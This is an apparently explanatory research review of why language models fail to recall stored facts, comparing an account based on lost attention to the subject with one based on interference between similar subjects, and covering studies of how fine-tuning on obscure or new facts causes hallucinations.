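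*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) describes a similar divide in a wider panel of models asked about named people. Some often answer that the person is unknown, while others always produce a confident biography. How a model treats an unfamiliar name therefore seems to depend heavily on its later training, and its refusal rate is a poor measure of how well it recognises names.

### Recognising the name, holding the fact and using it

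The evidence is strongest for recognition, although a model's answer about whether it recognises a subject can differ from what a probe detects inside it. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna on invented names, and they claimed to recognise a specific person for 14% to 20% of them. The test didn't measure their internal signals, so the error could be in recognition itself or in how the models put it into words.

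Recognition is only weak evidence that the model knows a particular fact about the subject. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found that simple statistics of Polish models' internal values separated familiar from unfamiliar names at every model size, with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98. Yet the number of familiar athletes about whom the models gave reliable facts rose from 0 of 42 to 19 of 42 as the models grew.

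The relation in the question matters as well as the subject's name. Lu and colleagues propose that a model invents answers more readily when the relation is close to linear, meaning that roughly the same simple transformation maps any subject's vector to its answer. Such a transformation gives a plausible answer even for a subject that doesn't exist, which may hide the gap in the model's knowledge. Invented answers were indeed more often of the right type for the more linear relations. A signal that depended only on the name could not explain differences between relations.

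Che and Li come closest to testing whether a model uses a fact it has stored. They asked 500 questions twice, once with the subject's common name (such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free") and once with a rare alias ("BFP4F"). Accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name, so in at least some of these cases the model had stored the answer but didn't retrieve it when given the alias. Copying the whole vector at the subject's last token from the common-name prompt into the alias prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points, while copying only the value of the known latent lowered it by 0.2 points.

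The subject's vector therefore contains whatever the alias fails to supply, but the recognition latent alone doesn't carry it. The missing part could be the attributes themselves or something in the key that draws attention to them. Separating these would require copying the keys and the content independently, then checking both the attention weights and the answers. Without that test, the change in attention that Ferrando and colleagues found is a plausible but undemonstrated way for a model to miss a fact it has stored.

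## How can training teach a model to attend less to the subject?

Developers train most language models in at least two stages. Pretraining uses an enormous body of text and stores most of the model's facts in its weights. Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of examples, such as questions with their correct answers, to teach the model to respond in the form its users want. Ghosal and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can hide facts stored during pretraining. In their account, fine-tuning on questions about poorly stored facts teaches the model to attend less to the subject and more to the generic words of the question, even when every training answer is true.

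Earlier explanations of what makes good fine-tuning data did not predict this. One was that truthful examples lead a model to imitate a reliable speaker, another that examples familiarise it with the question-and-answer format, and a third that examples should contain only facts from pretraining. Under all three, a true fact about an obscure actor should work as well as one about a famous actor, provided that both facts appeared in the pretraining text.

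Ghosal and colleagues first compared such facts in an artificial language, so they could control everything the model saw. Each fact had three tokens, one each for the subject, relation and answer. A few subjects appeared very often in pretraining, and most appeared rarely. Fine-tuning replaced the relation token with a new one that stood for a question's wording. Although the model could complete every fact in its original form, fine-tuning on the most popular subjects gave 10% better accuracy on new questions than fine-tuning on the least popular ones. The gap shrank when subjects appeared more evenly in pretraining or when pretraining lasted longer, so the model had evidently stored the rare facts, but less firmly.

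### A transformer with one layer

To explain the gap, Ghosal and colleagues analysed a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. Its prompt has two tokens, the subject and the question wording, and the model answers from the second. Every token has a fixed vector at right angles to all the others. Multiplying a token's vector by the value matrix V gives one number for each possible answer, which can be called the token's support for that answer. The score of an answer is then

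score = a × support from the subject + (1 − a) × support from the question

where a is the attention weight on the subject. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the answer with the highest score wins.

The salience of a fact, S, is the subject's support for the correct answer. In symbols,

S = φ(answer)ᵀ V φ(subject)

where φ is a token's fixed vector. Salience depends only on the value matrix, which holds everything this model knows. Attention determines how much of that support reaches the output. The two can therefore vary independently, and a model can keep a fact at full strength while paying too little attention to the subject to use it.

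Even this small model can memorise many facts. In one construction, each subject gives one point to every answer that appeared with it, and each relation does the same. With equal attention, an answer scores 1 if it gets points from both and ½ if it gets a point from only one. This fails for some sets of facts with one answer per question, although Ghosal and colleagues present it as proof that the model can memorise any such set. Suppose one person was born in Paris and died in London, and another was born in London and died in Paris. Both cities then get points from the subject and the relation in every question, so they tie. No other way of assigning points gets all four facts right at equal attention. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, avoid the problem by assuming that different relations have different answers,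 as presidents and capitals do. Ghosal and colleagues' main theorem about attention still holds, because it starts from a model that already answers every question correctly.

### How low attention hides a stored fact

The theorem takes a value matrix with which the model gets every answer right at equal attention. It also assumes that the question wording supports some answers more than others, and that every answer is correct for at least one subject. Under these conditions, changing the attention parameters alone can make some answers wrong. The facts at risk are those whose correct answer is not the one that the question wording supports most. Such a fact is lost when

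a × S ≤ (1 − a) × d

where d is the difference between the question's support for its most supported answer and its support for the correct one. Rearranged, the fact is lost when a is at or below d / (S + d). The higher the salience, the further attention has to fall.

For example, a model might be asked the occupation of two botanists, one it knows well and one obscure. The well-known botanist's name supports "botanist" with strength S = 4, and the obscure one's with S = 1. The question's wording supports "actor" with strength 2 and "botanist" not at all. If the model gives a fraction a of its attention to the name and the rest to the wording, "botanist" scores aS and "actor" scores 2(1 − a).

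| Attention to the subject | "Botanist", S = 4 | "Botanist", S = 1 | "Actor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The model gets the strong fact right when attention to the subject exceeds 1/3, but gets the weak fact right only when attention exceeds 2/3. At 0.5, it gets only the weak fact wrong. At 0.3, it answers "actor" for both, although the value matrix has not changed.

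Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover the weak fact, because the model already gets it wrong at equal attention. It would cover a fact with a strength of 2.5. The model gets that fact right when attention to the subject is 0.5, but gets it wrong once attention falls to about 0.44, well before it gets the strong fact wrong.

The example leaves out most of what happens in a real prompt. A name can support wrong answers, such as the botanist's country, and the wording of the question may also give some support to "botanist". The example gives both botanists the same attention, although a model may attend more to a name it recognises. Because the example has only two tokens, any attention the subject loses goes to the question. In a large model, much of it could instead go to an attention sink, such as the first token of the prompt, which would weaken the subject's information without strengthening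 the generic answer.

### What a training step changes

Fine-tuning adjusts the attention parameters to make the correct answer to each training question more probable. In the one-layer model, the direction of the adjustment depends on a comparison between the two tokens. Ghosal and colleagues define a token's relevance as

relevance = support for the correct answer − average support for all answers

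where the average weights each answer by the probability that the model currently gives it. A token with high relevance would improve the prediction if the model attended to it more. The training step therefore shifts attention towards the subject when the subject's relevance is higher, and towards the question wording when the wording's relevance is higher.

One of their training questions asks for the occupation of Edwin Wallock, an obscure actor. The weights probably store little about Wallock, but the wording of the question already makes "actor" likely. Attending more to the wording would raise the probability of "actor" more than attending more to the name would, so the training step lowers the attention score of Wallock's name and raises that of the question token.

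The rise in the question token's score takes attention away from every subject, including the botanists, because that token appears in every question with the same wording and attention weights must sum to 1. A training step on a question about Vanessa Angel, a much better-known actor, lowers the token's score and raises attention to every subject if her name supports "actor" more strongly than the wording does. Ghosal and colleagues note that the argument requires only that the prompt end with a token that isn't specific to the subject, so the subject doesn't have to come first.

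Suppose the model starts with equal attention on the subject and the question token, and many small training steps on obscure actors together raise the question token's score by 0.69. Attention to a subject that was not in the training questions then falls from 1/2 to 1/3. At that point, even the strong botanist fact only ties with "actor".

But low salience alone does not push attention away from the subject. The next table applies the formula to three training facts. Attention starts out equal, "actor" and "botanist" are the only possible answers, and the question wording again supports "actor" with strength 2.

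| Training fact | Salience | Subject's relevance | Question's relevance | Attention to all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known actor | 4 | 0.19 | 0.09 | Rises |
| Obscure actor | 1 | 0.18 | 0.36 | Falls |
| Obscure botanist | 1 | 0.62 | −1.24 | Rises |

The model stores facts about the obscure botanist as weakly as facts about the obscure actor, but training on the botanist has the opposite effect. The question's wording points to the wrong answer for the botanist, so the model does better by relying on what little it has stored about the subject. The harmful training examples are weakly stored facts that the model could have guessed from the question's wording. A fine-tuning set with many common answers would contain a lot of these, while a set of obscure people with unusual occupations might not do this kind of damage. The theorem is consistent with this because it compares the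 two relevances, but the summary that obscure facts teach a model to ignore subjects is too broad.

Ghosal and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer on their artificial language to test the theory. Once it had learned the facts, its attention weight on the relation token approached 1 during fine-tuning, the weight on the subject fell towards 0, and accuracy dropped steeply.

### Popularity as a stand-in for salience

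No single matrix in a large model holds the facts, so researchers can't read off a fact's salience in the same way. Ghosal and colleagues use popularity as a substitute in their experiments. For the one-layer model, they prove that if a fact appears n times during a single pass through the training text, its salience is at least n multiplied by a positive constant and the learning rate. The proof assumes that the parameters stay within fixed bounds and that the subject does not appear too often without the fact.

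That last condition may fail for famous people, whose names can appear far more often than any one fact about them. Still, recent models offer some support for using popularity as a rough guide. Google Research compared facts from the most and least visited Wikipedia pages in 13 models. In 10 of them, the two groups differed more in how often the model could recall facts it had stored than in how often it had stored them. This is roughly what we would expect if rare facts have low salience, although the comparison did not examine attention.

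### The controlled test on PopQA

Popular and obscure subjects tend to have different kinds of answers, so a simple comparison between them could mislead. To address this, Ghosal and colleagues built a test called PopQA-Controlled from PopQA, a collection of short questions about subjects of widely varying popularity. They took the questions about countries, sports and occupations and kept only those with the most common answer in each category, which were "USA", "soccer" and "actor". They then split these questions by the subject's popularity and fine-tuned one model on each half.

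The two training sets had the same relations and answers. For example, one set included a question about the occupation of Vanessa Angel (popularity score 157,667), and the other included the same question about Edwin Wallock (68). The test questions covered the same three relations but excluded all three training answers, so a model that had only learned to say "actor" would get every occupation question wrong.

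| Training | Accuracy on the test questions |
|---|---|
| None | 20.1% |
| Popular subjects | 44.5% |
| Obscure subjects | 37.4% |

Different answers or relations cannot explain the difference of 7.1 percentage points. But training on obscure subjects raised accuracy by 17.3 points over the model without fine-tuning, so any harm it did was smaller than the benefit of fine-tuning. Much of that benefit probably came from learning to answer in the expected form. Neither model can have stopped using the subject altogether, since both often gave answers that never occurred in their training questions.

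In another respect, the test is the most favourable one for the theory, because every training question within a relation had the same answer, so a model could get them all right from the wording alone. A shortcut rarely works so consistently on ordinary fine-tuning data. Ghosal and colleagues report only accuracy, not which wrong answers the models gave. If training on obscure subjects strengthens the shortcut, the extra errors should mostly be "USA", "soccer" and "actor". Other wrong answers would suggest a different cause.

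Results by subject popularity give the theory more specific support. The two models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions, and the gap between them widened as less popular subjects were added. The theory predicts this because a model that attends less to the subject can still recall a strongly stored fact when it can no longer recall a weakly stored one. The pattern also makes it unlikely that a model simply did best on questions that resembled its training data, since training on popular subjects should then have helped most with popular test subjects.

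They then compared attention in the two fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B. For each head, they took the largest attention weight from the last position to any token of the subject, then averaged these weights over the heads in each layer and over the test questions. After the first few layers, the model trained on obscure subjects attended noticeably less to the subject than the other model. Attention maps for individual questions showed the same difference.

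So the predicted falls in attention and accuracy both occurred in a real model, but it is still unclear whether the first caused the second. The comparison uses only attention weights, and averaging them over all heads mixes the few heads that extract facts with many that do other things. Lower attention could even be a result of poorer recall, if fine-tuning changed the subject's vector in earlier layers and made it a worse match for later heads' queries.

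### Larger and more varied training sets

Ghosal and colleagues repeated the accuracy comparison on the full PopQA set, on EntityQuestions, another collection of short factual questions, and on history questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They used Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B without any earlier chat training, and tuned the training settings separately for each dataset. Training on the more popular half beat training on the less popular half by about 6 percentage points on PopQA and 4 on EntityQuestions. For MMLU they had no popularity scores, so they ranked questions by how well the pretrained model predicted them. Ghosal and colleagues give these results for the history questions:

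| Training questions | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| More familiar half | 61.4% | 68.7% |
| Less familiar half | 55.6% | 59.4% |
| All | 58.8% | 67.4% |

Both models did better when trained on the more familiar half of the questions than on the whole set. On PopQA and EntityQuestions, training on the best popular subset matched or beat training on the full set, and a random half did almost as well as the popular half. About half of the questions in the random half concern obscure subjects, but these did little damage when mixed with popular ones. The theory predicts this if well-known facts push attention back towards the subject.

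The MMLU result is weaker evidence about attention. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a letter, which the wording can't suggest the way it can suggest "actor", and many history questions have no single subject. Questions that a model predicts poorly may also be harder or badly written, which could make them worse training material for reasons unrelated to attention.

Later experiments on newer models complicate the advice to train on well-known facts. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how well a model knew each fact by having it complete many differently worded sentences about the fact and counting the share it got right. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on one level of mastery at a time, using 1,920 questions each time from ten topics about locations. In the table, "weakly known" test facts are those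 that the pretrained model completed correctly at least once but no more than 25% of the time.

| Mastery of the training facts | Weakly known facts, same topics | Weakly known facts, other topics | Average over all mastery levels, same topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never correct | 16.1% | 15.9% | 45.5% |
| Up to 25% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 52.7% |
| 25–50% | 36.6% | 25.0% | 57.5% |
| 50–75% | 27.2% | 21.7% | 55.2% |
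| Above 75% | 24.3% | 17.7% | 53.9% |

Training on facts that the model never completed correctly gave the worst results, which agrees with Ghosal and colleagues. The other results conflict with their theory-based recommendation to train on well-known facts even when the model will face obscure questions. Here, training on the best-mastered facts gave poor results on weakly known ones, and training on half-mastered facts gave the best average. Llama-3-70B showed much the same pattern. Part of the advantage of training on weakly known facts may come from learning which answers are common within a topic, since this advantage was much smaller on other topics.

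The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because a popular half contains facts at many levels of mastery. The one-layer formula may also explain why the middle group succeeded. Both relevances shrink as the model's probability for the correct answer approaches 1, so training on a fully mastered fact hardly changes attention. Ye and colleagues did not measure attention, so this explanation is a guess.

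*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) is consistent with the original advice for longer texts. Fine-tuning on text the model had written and judged to be true reduced false statements more than fine-tuning on verified facts. When a model writes its own text, it presumably uses facts it can already retrieve.

### Hidden or erased?

The theorem is about facts that remain in the weights, so if fine-tuning on obscure subjects works as it describes, a suitable prompt might recover the missing answers. In *From Parameters to Prompts*, Gong, Huang and Liang (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on either known or unknown facts, then placed worked examples before the test questions. On EntityQuestions, the model trained on unknown facts had 28.3% accuracy without examples, compared with 40.3% for the model trained on known facts. With examples, the figures were 41.6% and 43.5%. On PopQA, the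 examples eliminated a 5.5-point gap.

The facts that a few examples brought back had not been erased, which supports the idea of hidden knowledge. The examples included reasoning about the subject, which may have made the model use the name more. They could also have replaced a bad habit from fine-tuning with a better one, without changing the model's attention to the subject. The recovery may look a little better than it was, since Gong and colleagues reported whichever set of examples worked best for the model trained on unknown facts. On MMLU the gap grew from about 3 points to 13. Gong and colleagues counted a fact as "unknown" if the model got it wrong under every prompt they tried, so some of these facts may have been absent from the weights rather than weakly stored.

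Gong and colleagues also have another theory of the gap, in which knowledge is a graph and training on one fact can strengthen similar facts about similar subjects. Well-known subjects have more neighbours in the graph, so training on them helps with more questions. This theory also predicts better results from training on known facts, but it doesn't require attention to the subject to fall. We can't tell from the accuracy results alone which theory is right.

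A model can have trouble producing an answer it has stored even without this kind of training. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes cases where a model ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate but did not produce it in 1,000 attempts. The one-layer theorem shows one way this can happen.

### From one layer to dozens

The proof shows that a transformer can stop recalling a stored fact because of changes in attention alone, and that ordinary training steps can move it in that direction. The proof relies on assumptions that don't hold for deep models, so it doesn't establish how often this happens in large ones.

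The early layers of a deep model build up the subject's vector, which never changes in the one-layer model. Geva and colleagues found that the subject's tokens stay relevant to the prediction until about two thirds of the way through the network. Fine-tuning could damage this build-up and make the model lose the fact. It could also strengthen the MLP layers at the last position, which raise the scores of common answers. Either change would produce more generic answers without any attention imbalance.

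In a deep model, information about the subject can still reach the answer by other routes when one head attends less to it. It is also less certain that one training step affects every subject equally. That claim assumes the vector at the last token contains nothing specific to the subject, which is true only in the first layer. In later layers, this vector may already contain information about the name, so its query can differ between subjects.

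Salience may not protect a fact against other kinds of training either. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that, among facts that models already answered correctly, popular ones were more likely to go wrong when fine-tuning changed related facts. This is consistent with the theorem, which keeps the stored facts fixed and varies only attention. In practice, fine-tuning changes both, and strong links to other facts may then make a fact more prone to error.

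Nichani and colleagues found a similar tendency in a different one-layer model, which is trained from scratch and must pick out the subject and relation from among irrelevant tokens. They prove that when subjects greatly outnumber relations, the model goes through a stage in which it predicts from the relation alone. At that stage, it would answer a question about the capital of France by naming some country's capital more or less at random. It later learns to use the subject and eventually answers every question correctly. Relying on the question's wording is therefore an easy first solution, but the proof does not show that fine-tuning makes a model return to it.

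*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar stage in eight-layer transformers trained on biographies of invented people. Early in training, the models learned which answers were common for each attribute, and their attention to the names fell. It rose again before they began to recall facts about individuals. To test whether these attention patterns affected learning, the researchers trained new models with patterns copied from various points in an earlier run. Patterns from the early stage slowed learning even more than those of an untrained model, and later patterns sped it up. Attention to the name therefore affects how well a model learns facts, at least in a network of this size.

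A second experiment in the same study shows that training on rare subjects need not be harmful. The model had been trained often on 8,000 people and less often on another 120,000, and it recalled about half of the facts about the second group. Further training on that group raised its accuracy to nearly 70%, with no sudden loss of earlier knowledge. But the experiment measured recall of the same people in the same style of biography. Ghosal and colleagues changed the format to questions and tested subjects that were not in the fine-tuning data, where a habit of relying on the wording would do the most harm.

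Experiments with wholly new facts, such as those in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), raise a separate question, because training cannot suppress a fact that the model never stored. For weakly stored facts, researchers could run a more direct test based on the copying method of Zucchet and colleagues. They could take the two models from PopQA-Controlled and insert the attention patterns of the one trained on popular subjects into the other as it answers. If this restored most of the missing 7 points of accuracy, lost attention would be the likely cause. If accuracy barely changed, the damage would be in what the attention heads read or in how later layers use it.

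## Does lost attention explain the errors caused by fine-tuning on new facts?

Fine-tuning data often contains facts the model has never stored, such as details about a recent product or a person rarely mentioned on the web. Learning these facts can make the model give wrong answers to questions about other subjects that it used to answer correctly. One explanation is that such training teaches the model to attend less to the subject of a question. Another is that the new facts interfere with similar facts already in the weights.

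In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) varied the share of new facts in a set of short questions and answers used for fine-tuning. The models learned answers that contained new facts much more slowly than answers they already knew. As they learned the new facts, their tendency to give wrong answers about older knowledge rose linearly.

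Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later repeated the experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, and their results show when the damage occurs. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B each question 20 times, with different worked examples in the prompt. They called a fact known if the model always got it right and unknown if it never did, and dropped the rest. They then trained the model on 8,000 facts of each kind and tested it on held-out known facts.

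In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93%. The model then began to learn the new facts, and accuracy fell to 78%. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy ended at about 96%, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, final accuracy was 11 to 12 percentage points lower with new facts than without them.

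### Training on invented people

It is hard to know which real facts a model has seen before. Dang, Hu and colleagues avoided this problem in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* by inventing 3,000 people with names like "Darreus Hsiao". Their dataset, Biography-Reasoning, lists a birth year, a death year, a university and a major for each person.

They first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of these people, each reworded up to 50 times, so that it would store the facts. For fine-tuning, they took known facts from 1,000 of those 2,000 people and used the other 1,000 only in the test questions. They took the new facts from the remaining 1,000 people, whose biographies the model had never seen.

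The researchers fine-tuned the baseline model on known facts of all four types. For each of four other models, they replaced the known facts of one type with new ones, so that every training question about majors, for example, concerned a person unknown to the model. The table shows the average results for these four models.

| Test questions | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy with one type new | Relative fall |
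|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of fact | 54.0% | 24.9% | 54% |
| Other types | 54.0% | 52.5% | 3% |
| Real questions | 19.9% | 16.4% | 18% |

The paper reports relative falls, so the 54% in the first row is a loss of 29 percentage points. An earlier version gave falls of 56%, 1% and 9%. The effect on the real questions, which come from EntityQuestions, is evidently less stable than the others, ranging from 7% to 14% with shorter or longer fine-tuning. Even the baseline answered only a fifth of these questions correctly, although the researchers had picked facts that the original model could answer at least some of the time. Much of the loss on real questions therefore had causes other than the new facts.

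The large effect on facts of the same type is better supported. Dang and colleagues found a relative fall of 81% in Qwen3-8B and 74% in Qwen2.5-32B, though they trained these models for only one pass and at half the usual learning rate. When they used only real facts, from four EntityQuestions relations, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on the affected relation fell by 37%.

Keeping a few known facts of the same type considerably reduced the loss of accuracy. The researchers replaced between 5% and 100% of one type with new facts, and either kept the remaining known facts of that type or removed them. When they kept them, accuracy fell slowly until new facts dominated, then steeply. When they removed them, even a small number of new facts severely reduced accuracy. Removing them also gave the model less practice on that kind of question, which may explain part of the difference.

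### Attention to the name

Dang and colleagues looked for what had changed inside the models by measuring attention to the person's name as the model produced the first token of the fact. They averaged the attention weights over layers 12 to 24 of 28, where attention to names was highest. As the share of new facts grew, accuracy and attention to names fell together, and both fell faster when no known facts of that type remained.

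These are attention weights, so they don't show how much information the heads moved from the name. The model also can't have stopped using names altogether. After 20 passes through the training data, it answered more than 95% of the training questions about strangers correctly. Birth years in this dataset are random numbers between 1800 and 1980, so the model could not have inferred them from the wording of a question. Yet its accuracy for the people in the test was still 49% below the baseline on the affected type of fact.

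Lost attention could still explain that result. In the one-layer theory, a model can recall a strongly stored fact even when it attends too little to the subject to recall a weaker one, and 20 rounds of training would store the new facts strongly. But the model's habit would have to be to rely less on names, rather than to ignore them completely.

The damage also spread to questions with similar wording. The researchers tested this with questions that require a step of reasoning, such as whether someone's birth year is odd. Training on new facts lowered accuracy on the original questions by 26% on average. Accuracy fell by 19% on questions with nearly the same words and meaning, and by 17% on questions with similar words but a different meaning, such as whether the birth year is even. It fell by only 7% on questions that kept the meaning but changed most of the words.

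We would expect this if the model had learned to attend more to particular words in the question, because any attention taken from the name must go to other tokens. But MLP layers at those words, or at the last position, could also cause it by learning to respond to a familiar phrase with a particular set of answers.

### Restoring attention and accuracy

If known facts strengthen attention to names, ending training with a few of them might repair the damage. Dang and colleagues call this method KnownPatch. They trained a model on new facts of all four types, then finished with known facts that made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the data. For comparison, they trained another model on the same mixture in random order.

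With 20% known facts placed at the end of training, accuracy on the invented people nearly matched that of a model trained only on known facts, and accuracy on the real questions was slightly higher. Attention to names also recovered. Even 5% known facts worked substantially better when placed at the end than when mixed in with the other training data. The method also helped with a type of fact that was missing from the final batch.

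KnownPatch is good evidence that much of the lost knowledge was still in the weights. The people in the test never appeared in fine-tuning, so the final batch could not have taught the model their birth years or universities again. KnownPatch is weaker evidence that lost attention caused the errors, because the final batch changed all of the model's parameters. It might have repaired the vectors for names or reduced the scores of recently learned answers, and attention might have recovered as a result.

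A second experiment comes closer to an intervention on attention. While training on new facts, the researchers added a penalty for changing the outputs of the attention layers:

total loss = ordinary training loss + 25 × divergence of attention outputs from their original values

The penalty greatly reduced errors on the affected type of fact and on the real questions. The researchers conclude that changes in attention are a key contributing factor. On the real questions, however, attention to names fell further with the penalty than without it, even though accuracy was higher. This is the opposite of what we would expect if lost attention caused the errors.

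Dang and colleagues explain that training on known facts normally increases attention to names, and that the penalty blocks this increase too. When they applied the penalty to the baseline, attention to names fell by 9.2% and accuracy by 3.7%. This may explain why attention was low under the penalty, but not why performance on the real questions improved despite the low attention.

By keeping an attention layer's output stable, the penalty also limits changes to the subject's vector, not just to the attention weights. The output depends on both, and earlier MLP layers help produce the vector. The experiment shows that protecting the information passed between tokens reduces the errors, but it doesn't show whether the benefit came from stabilizing the weights or the vector.

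### Interference between similar subjects

Kaplan and colleagues attribute the errors to the content of the new facts. In their account, a model stores facts about similar subjects in overlapping ways, so learning a fact about one subject also changes its answers about others. They illustrate this with "Bergadena", a place name they made by combining Bergamo and Pasadena. After the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, it becomes more likely to place Milan there.

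Their mathematical version treats the model's store of facts as one matrix W. Each subject has a vector k and each possible answer has a vector u. The score of answer y for subject x is

score = uᵧᵀ W kₓ

A training step on a new fact then changes the score of answer y for some other subject by

change = η × [uᵧ · (u_new − ū)] × (k_new · k_other)

Here η is the learning rate, u_new is the vector for the new fact's answer, and ū is the average answer vector, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The last factor measures how similar the two subjects are. If the subject vectors have length 1, a step that raises the score of "Greece" by 0.10 for Bergadena also raises it by 0.07 for a city with a similarity of 0.7. One step rarely changes an answer, but thousands can add up until a wrong country scores higher than the right one.

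To test this, the researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the countries of 1,000 to 1 million invented places. Some had names like Bergadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million name-like places, but never by more than about 4 points with random identifiers.

They also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of a name with pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, the average cosine similarity between the subjects' vectors and those of real cities was 0.45 for identifiers, 0.58 and 0.64 for the two kinds of intermediate name, and 0.71 for name-like places. Training on 10,000 facts about each kind of subject lowered accuracy on real places by 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points, in the same order.

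This result counts against the simplest version of the lost-attention explanation. Every condition used the same question ("Which country is X located in?") and the same number of unknown facts. If training on unknown facts taught the model a general habit of attending less to the subject, training on random identifiers should have done similar harm. The result also counts against the idea that fine-tuning teaches a model to answer whether or not it has grounds to, since training rewarded that equally for both kinds of subject.

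The attention account could still be right if the habit depends on the kind of subject. This is possible in a deep model because an attention head's query can differ between identifiers and place names. Kaplan and colleagues did not measure attention, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened.

Their mathematical model is also only a rough guide. A similarity of 0.45 is not close to zero, yet training on a million identifiers did little harm. The researchers use the model only to predict which conditions will cause more forgetting, not how much. The mathematical model treats the subjects' vectors as fixed, but they moved in the experiments. At layer 14, the vectors of held-out subjects drifted by about 11% (measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity) when the language model learned 10,000 name-like places. The drift was about 5% with identifiers, and most of that came from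 learning the question format.

Interference could also explain much of what happened with Biography-Reasoning. All the invented people have an English first name and one of 250 Chinese surnames, so the new people's names closely resemble those in the test. Learning new birth years would raise the scores of incorrect years, which compete with the right answer when a question asks for a birth year but not when it asks for a university. Performance would therefore fall a lot on the affected type of question and only a little on the others. The success of KnownPatch is harder to explain if interference erases facts, but Kaplan and colleagues allow that interference may only make them harder to retrieve.

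Both accounts also predict that accuracy will fall most on weakly stored facts. With less attention to the subject, the model would lose access to these facts first, and a small amount of interference would be enough to make a wrong answer more likely than the right one. Kaplan and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on facts it knew less reliably fell from about 64% to 43%, a larger loss than for well-known facts.

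### What freezing parameters shows

Kaplan and colleagues also repeated the original experiment, with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, while training only part of the model.

| Parameters trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| MLP layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, with no new facts in training | – | 95.8% |

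Training only the MLP layers did as much damage as training the whole model, so the damage does not require any change to the attention parameters. Attention patterns can still change when those parameters are frozen, because freezing fixes the matrices that produce queries and keys but not the vectors they act on, which change in every layer above the first MLP. If training moves the subject's vector so that its key matches the query less well, attention to the subject falls. Interference might therefore cause the loss of attention, which then leads to the errors.

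The attention-only result has a different weakness. That model kept its old knowledge but learned almost none of the new facts, so it can't show what changes in attention do while a model is learning them. Kaplan and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. When they trained smaller parts of the MLP layers, the model learned 9% or 24% of the new facts and its accuracy on held-out facts was 92% or 88%. Forgetting followed the amount of new material learned, whichever parameters they froze. (One passage in the paper says that training all the attention parameters together does not prevent forgetting, but this contradicts the paper's own results.)

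The attention-only training result is some evidence against the simplest attention account, in which questions about unknown facts quickly teach a model to stop attending to the subject. Half of the training questions were about unknown facts, and the attention parameters were free to adapt to them, yet accuracy on held-out facts hardly fell. However, the other half were about known facts with the same relations, which may have limited the damage. In the Biography-Reasoning experiments, the damage was worst when a type of fact had no known examples. Nobody appears to have tried attention-only training under those conditions.

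### Learning new facts without the damage

Freezing suits developers who only want to teach a model a format. For those who want it to learn new facts, Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation. They train the model on known facts for one pass, save a copy, and continue training on the full mixture with a penalty for departing from the copy's output probabilities. The model learned 93.4% of the new facts, almost as many as with ordinary training. Its accuracy on held-out facts ended about 2 points below its peak, compared with 15 points under ordinary training.

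Penalizing changes to the weights worked much less well than self-distillation, leaving accuracy on held-out facts at about 80% to 83% rather than 91%. The researchers argue that weight penalties restrain all changes alike, whereas self-distillation resists the ones that alter answers. In a test with 10,000 invented places, applying the self-distillation penalty to only the 76 most probable tokens at each position worked as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary, while applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect.

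Self-distillation also limited the drift of the subjects' vectors to about 5%, the same as with random identifiers. This fits the interference account, but a method that keeps a model's answers stable could equally keep its attention stable.

Both of Kaplan and colleagues' remedies also worked on Alpaca, a set of general instructions in which facts appear only incidentally. After ordinary training on 15,000 examples, accuracy on held-out facts was 7.4 points below the highest value in any run. The gap was 1.7 points with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. The test had only 229 questions, so a difference of a point or so means little.

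### Evidence from a smaller model

Zucchet and colleagues considered the attention explanation and mostly rejected it. When they fine-tuned their eight-layer transformer on biographies of new people, its accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, but its attention patterns changed very little throughout fine-tuning. They then reproduced the main effects in a small network with an MLP and no attention layers, so learning new facts can damage recall of old ones without any change in attention.

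In their experiment, the collapse came before the model had learned much about the new people. Kaplan and colleagues found that forgetting came after the model had learned new facts, so both studies point to interference but differ on its timing. Mixing biographies of the original people into the training data helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial collapse.

The attention patterns may have stayed stable because this model read biographies in both stages of training and never had to adapt to a new format. The models in the Biography-Reasoning experiments first read biographies and then had to answer questions, which gave them new wording to learn from. If attention changes more when the format changes, both findings could be correct.

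### Separating attention from interference

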